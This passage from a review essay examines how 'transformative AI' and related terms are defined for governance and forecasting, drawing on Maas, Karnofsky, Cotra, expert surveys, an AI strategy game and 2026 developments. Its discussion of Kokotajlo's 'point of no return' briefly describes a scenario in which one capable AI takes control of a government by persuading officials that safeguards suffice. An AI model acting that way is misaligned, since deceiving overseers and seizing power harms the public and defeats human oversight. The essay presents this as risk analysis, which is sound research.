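Matthijs Maas examined this need in a 2023 review of terminology, the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which collects 101 definitions of 69 terms. Good legal definitions, on the criteria that Maas takes from Jonas Schuett, cover neither too much nor too little, and are precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Maas adds a proposed criterion of "ex ante clarity": one should be able to tell whether a given model meets the definition before its deployment, and ideally before its development. The review sorts the terms into four families:

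| What the definition is based on | Examples | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form of the system | AGI, human-level AI, general-purpose AI | Familiar, and independent of any one technical method | Ambiguous and hard to measure |
| The route to building it | Models above a threshold of training compute, brain emulation | Close to actual research | Can become obsolete when methods change |
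| Its effects on society | Transformative AI, radically transformative AI | Draws on historical precedents | Hard to apply until the effects appear |
| Its critical capabilities | Rogue AI, frontier AI in some senses | Identifies the dangers of most concern | Nobody can list every danger in advance |

Much of what Maas writes about form-based terms supports Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone. Such terms carry cultural baggage and go in and out of fashion. Some people dismiss AGI as speculative, which delays action, while others treat it as inevitable, which shuts down debate about whether to build it. Researchers also disagree about how to test for AGI. Focusing on a system's form can mean overlooking its effects on society, which the law usually aims to address.

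But Maas also gives a reason, missing from the article, to keep the term AGI. The leading laboratories say they are trying to build AGI, and using their term lets the public ask whether it wants AGI and hold them accountable for pursuing it. This is useful even to people who think the laboratories will fail. Form-based terms are also easier for the public to understand, and they encourage policymakers to look beyond the latest product.

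Maas favours the family of terms that includes "transformative AI" for research but doubts its use in regulation. These terms keep attention on society as a whole, but people may be able to tell that a system is transformative only after it has spread through the economy. Historical analogies can also mislead, and the terms are jargon. According to the forum post, too, "transformative AI" is likely to work worse with non-specialists than "advanced AI" or "general-purpose AI". Maas also notes that courts in many jurisdictions read a statutory term in its ordinary sense. Most people who met Karnofsky's definition thought it described a smaller change than he meant, and a judge might do the same.

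Narayanan and Kapoor object to impact-based definitions more fundamentally, using the example of OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not allow. A laboratory test of the system alone therefore could not show whether it meets the definition. Morris and colleagues had noticed a similar difficulty and proposed defining AGI by what a system could do, whether or not it is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor think this only encourages developers to chase benchmark scores.

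Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include the word "potential" in their definitions, but this is only a partial answer. They admit that nobody can be certain of a system's effects in advance, and that claims about which developments lead to which level are likely to be "highly subjective and uncertain". They suggest combining the judgements of many experts. A ministry could use those judgements for planning, but they would hardly be enough for a court to fine a company.

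A better reply is that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone were writing for researchers, planners and decision-makers, not drafting a statute. Maas's review itself distinguishes definitions for studying AI from definitions for regulating it. A clear test also does not guarantee a good rule. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers above a fixed speed, and it had to revise the threshold six times within a decade as ordinary machines got faster. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry them through space without completing an orbit. Regulators can recognise such failures only if they understand, separately from the test, what the rule was supposed to prevent, and a description of impact can provide that understanding.

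Recent laws roughly follow this division. The European Union's AI Act, which began to apply to general-purpose AI models in August 2025, has stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk". These include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, unless the developer can show that it doesn't pose such a risk. The European Commission can also add models on other grounds, including how many businesses use them, a crude measure of adoption. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines by harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident.

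Neither law uses AGI or transformative AI as a trigger. Training compute is easy to check in advance, but Maas warns that it may not track the capabilities that matter. A compute trigger would also miss many of the systems at Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrow level, since surveillance software does not need an enormous model. The AI Act deals with some of these by regulating uses. For example, it restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places. Maas considers definitions based on dangerous capabilities the most promising for regulation, though many still need workable tests.

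### Who took up the terms

A few authors have adopted the article's vocabulary. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) uses "radically transformative AI" for the most advanced technology in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI. In *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024) adopt "transformative AI" for the same reasons as the article. They group AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence under a separate term, "Broadly Capable AI".

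They cite the article's levels but do not use them in their own definition, which covers any AI that could bring significant and far-reaching transformation across civilisation. They also write that transformative AI differs from the steam engine and the internet in its potential to be a general-purpose technology, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone already list steam power and the internet as general-purpose technologies.

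## Transformative AI as something to forecast

People can learn from a forecast only if someone can later check it. The forecaster has to describe an outcome, give a date and say how to tell whether the outcome happened. For example, "heavy rain tomorrow" becomes checkable once the forecaster names a weather station and a minimum rainfall in millimetres.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe outcomes broadly, as levels of change, but they give no probabilities and no rules for deciding whether a level has been reached. They leave this work to later research and suggest scenarios and Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's answers and then revise their own. These methods pool judgement well, but the experts still need to know exactly what they are estimating. Several people have tried to make the concept more measurable, some of them years before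 the article.

### Karnofsky's estimate and the 2018 survey

In his 2016 post introducing the definition, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by May 2036 at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Surveys played a small part in the estimate. He thought the most useful was Müller and Bostrom's poll of highly cited AI researchers, which implied a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence over the same period, but he suspected the respondents had given it little thought. He relied more on long discussions of the remaining technical obstacles with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were close friends of his, and he warned that they were not a representative sample.

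The estimate of "at least 10%" was good enough to help a grant-maker decide how much priority to give the subject, but it is hard to score as a forecast. Karnofsky wrote his detailed definition partly to help people tell whether transformative AI had arrived, but he expected them to use their own judgement, and two careful readers in 2036 might disagree. A probability of at least 10% is also compatible with either outcome.

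Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, tried to define transformative AI more precisely, as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans for at least half of economically useful work. In the summer of 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences, one of them devoted to human-level AI, and received 164 complete responses.

The questionnaire never used the term "transformative AI". It asked what share of the tasks that people do for pay AI systems could feasibly complete at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents also gave dates for five scenarios. Some involved many narrow systems that together covered a given share of tasks, and others a single broadly capable system. Counting from 2018, the median answers were:

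| Scenario | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% of tasks | 2023 | 2028 | 2047 |
| Narrow systems, 90% of tasks | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| One broad system, 90% of tasks | 2033 | 2051 | 2078 |
| Narrow systems, 99% of tasks | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| One broad system, 99% of tasks | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

The dates in 2023 have passed, but the forecasts are hard to judge because nobody had a list of all the paid tasks in the world and so could not check whether AI could do 40% of them. The answers to that question had covered the whole range of possibilities, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw little value in them as quantitative forecasts. The survey's warm-up questions are much easier to check. One asked for the probability that fully self-driving cars, able to drive anywhere without a human, would be available by the end of 2021, which did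 not happen.

The survey's questions also do not match its definition, because they concern what machines could do and the definition concerns the replacement of workers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their study supports no conclusion about economic impact, yet they also conclude that people should expect progress in AI to have a transformative impact on society by the end of the decade. That conclusion requires an assumption about adoption, which the survey did not cover.

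### Economic growth as a measure, and what it could miss

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed defining transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Annual growth would rise from about 3% to about 30%, and the economy would double in less than three years instead of 23.

Under the proviso about profitable use, software could qualify even if most firms were slow to adopt it. The definition therefore describes a capability by the economic growth it could produce. This makes it harder to check, because statisticians can measure how fast the economy is growing but not how fast it would grow if everyone who could profit from the software used it.

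In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) quotes this definition and objects to relying on growth at all. He thinks planners should care about the point of no return, his term for the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before growth speeds up. He criticises Cotra's definition and several other uses of world output but does not discuss the three levels.

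He argues that faster growth and a point of no return would each follow from some set of AI abilities after some delay, and that there is no particular reason to expect the same abilities or the same delay. To speed up the world economy, AI would probably have to do a large share of human work more cheaply than people do, while firms designed new products and built the factories to make them. Gaining control of a government might take only one very capable system, even if that system cost a million dollars a day to run. If the main opposition was a small group of safety researchers, persuading officials that existing safeguards were adequate might be enough.

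Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. He thinks it was fairly clear by then whose culture and institutions would spread most widely, and that people elsewhere could do little to change this. Yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The usual starting date for the industrial revolution is 1760, and Kokotajlo dates the real acceleration in world growth to about 1850. He grants that the analogy is far from perfect and that other cases might fit better.

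The example shows that a large and lasting shift in power can leave world output almost unchanged, but not how likely AI is to repeat the pattern. A critic might reply that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take over a country, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster world growth might require automating, say, 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks might already include enough to make a takeover possible. This answer is enough to defend his claim, which is only that the scenario is plausible.

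Cotra's proviso answers the part of the objection about delays in adoption, because it assumes that everyone who could profit from the software is already using it. The expensive system is a bigger problem for her definition. At a million dollars a day, the system would have few profitable uses, so it would not count as transformative however much political power it gained.

The objection applies much less to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions, because a point of no return is close to what they mean by a practically irreversible change. The conquest of the Americas would also meet their definitions, since it changed almost every part of life there and nobody in 1700 could have undone it. The objection applies more to their indicators, because the productivity bonus and the break in measures of well-being both depend on effects that have already spread. A forecaster who waited for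 either could miss a point of no return.

### Whether the lower levels would give warning

In their 2019 draft, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish four kinds of shift to radically transformative AI: incremental, accelerated, rapid and radical. The kind of shift matters most if people expect to see the middle level of transformative AI before the radical level and to use the time between them to prepare.

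An incremental shift would give the most warning. AI would first change society about as much as electricity did, and governments could adapt their laws and institutions before anything larger happened. In an accelerated shift, the early signs would still be useful, but a government that planned on the pace of the previous decade would fall behind. A rapid shift might leave time only for emergency measures. In a radical shift, an abrupt technical advance would bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution without a smaller transformation first, so any preparation would have to rely on forecasts alone.

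The article does not settle which level of transformation is most likely, and the historical cases differ. Steam power and the domestication of plants each began as an advance in one critical technology and contributed to a far larger transformation, while nuclear weapons stayed at the narrow level.

The productivity gains from electricity took a long time to appear in the statistics, so even an incremental shift could look abrupt there. If AI reached the middle level and then the radical level within ten years, the effects of the first might not appear in the productivity figures before AI reached the second. Early warning would have to come from what the systems could do and how people were using them.

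### Radically transformative AI in a game

Gruetzemacher has also worked on the kind of scenarios the article recommends. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe an early version of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as political leaders and technology executives. Each turn, they negotiate, choose policies and assign their AI researchers to projects. A "technology tree" shows which advances depend on which, and dice rolls determine whether a project succeeds.

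*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers the later version of the game, in which the tree has four levels and two branches, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning. Research at the fourth level leads to two kinds of system that count as radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which in the game means an agent that pursues goals, and the other is a collection of AI services that can together do the work of a general system.

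A team therefore reaches radically transformative AI by completing a research project, before the technology has changed society. The game has gone back to defining the term by capability instead of impact, with AGI as one of only two ways to qualify. This is understandable, since a player cannot assign researchers to "change on the scale of the industrial revolution". But it means the game assumes which systems would lead to radical change, a question the article left open.

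The game is better suited to exploring decisions than to predicting dates. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the parties' real decisions much more accurately than people who only imagined themselves in the parties' place. The designers built the timing of technical progress into the game, and no similar evidence supports that timing. Three of the designers also ran the 43 games that *Strategic Insights* analyses, and they acknowledge that the patterns they report therefore partly reflect their own expectations.

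### What forecasters asked about in 2025 and 2026

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* asked most respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Although the questions are logically similar, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance within 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that such framing effects remain substantial. It adds that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to know how far to trust their forecasts.

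The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to ask more precise questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report the first three rounds of a regular survey of 339 experts, together with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026. The panel's questions include several kinds of target:

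| Question | Kind of target | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040? | Capability | 60% |
| When will AI complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success? | Capability | 2030 |
| When will most panellists agree that AGI exists? | Capability and cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
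| What share of American work hours will generative AI assist in 2030? | Adoption | 18% |
| How large will AI's impact on society be by 2040? | Impact | Most likely comparable to electricity |

The question about impact uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, while level 10 is for events like the rise of humans. This question is the closest the survey comes to forecasting Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels. In 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by then, and a 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture.

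The match is only approximate. Silver's scale measures actual rather than potential impact and does not require the change to be irreversible. Murphy and colleagues also put the printing press in the same class as the industrial revolution, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone probably would not.

The same survey defines AGI as a system that can outperform a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, well below the 35% chance given for an impact as large as agriculture's by 2040. The comparison is rough because the 20% comes from medians and the 35% from averages. Still,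 it suggests that many experts think AI could have a very large impact before it meets a demanding definition of AGI, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue.

Over shorter periods, experts can expect impressive AI systems without expecting much faster economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 survey of economists, AI company employees and three other groups, found that the median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in standard medium-term forecasts.

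The panel settles some of its questions by asking its own members what has happened. This lets it forecast vague outcomes, but forecasting what experts will say in 2030 is different from forecasting events. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its first report after a reader pointed out an error about this distinction. Asking a panel to judge whether AI had become "transformative" would raise the same difficulty.

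### The article's own forecast, and AI in late 2026

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone come closest to a forecast in their conclusion, where they call it plausible that the middle level of transformative AI will arise "over the next decade".

Their source for the date is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which mentions transformative AI in its introduction but not in its survey questions. The 2016 survey asked 352 machine-learning researchers about high-level machine intelligence, the automation of all jobs, and 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry. The researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within nine years and expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. These answers are compatible with a change like electricity within a decade, but they are not a forecast of one. An earlier version of the article instead cited the 2018 conference survey, which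 fit somewhat better because it at least asked about a share of all paid work.

Large language models proved the better guess of the two routes that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named. They became the basis of the most widely used AI systems, and in 2024 *Strategic Insights*, with Gruetzemacher as its first author, compared the middle level with what people were beginning to see from generative AI. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a fixed record of past decisions, has mattered less. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models, but mostly by grading a model's new attempts at a problem.

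Whether AI had reached the middle level by late 2026 depends on which part of the definition is applied. The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, 14 years before the deadline in the panel's question. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted solutions to 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months. In 2016, researchers had given AI an even chance of routinely choosing and proving publishable theorems by about 2059. The famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had already posed, so they do not by themselves meet the requirement that AI choose which theorems to prove.

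AI in late 2026 easily reaches the middle level if it is judged by its potential. Systems that can settle famous conjectures might also speed up other sciences, which Karnofsky saw as one of the main routes to change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Someone who considers a modest probability of such change sufficient could already place these systems at the radical level.

Irreversibility supports a more limited conclusion. Mathematicians are unlikely to return to working without AI. A university could forbid its use, but researchers elsewhere would keep using it, and nobody could recall every copy of the capable models already released. This supports the narrow level if mathematics is important enough to count as a domain of society. The case is weaker in most other work, where many organisations still employ people who can do the job without AI, so going back would be expensive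 but probably not yet impossible.

Measured productivity gives the least support. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but this gain comes from spending on AI, not from using it. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". By this indicator, the middle level had not arrived. The decade that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allowed runs until 2032, and if AI follows the pattern of electricity, the productivity figures may still be inconclusive then.
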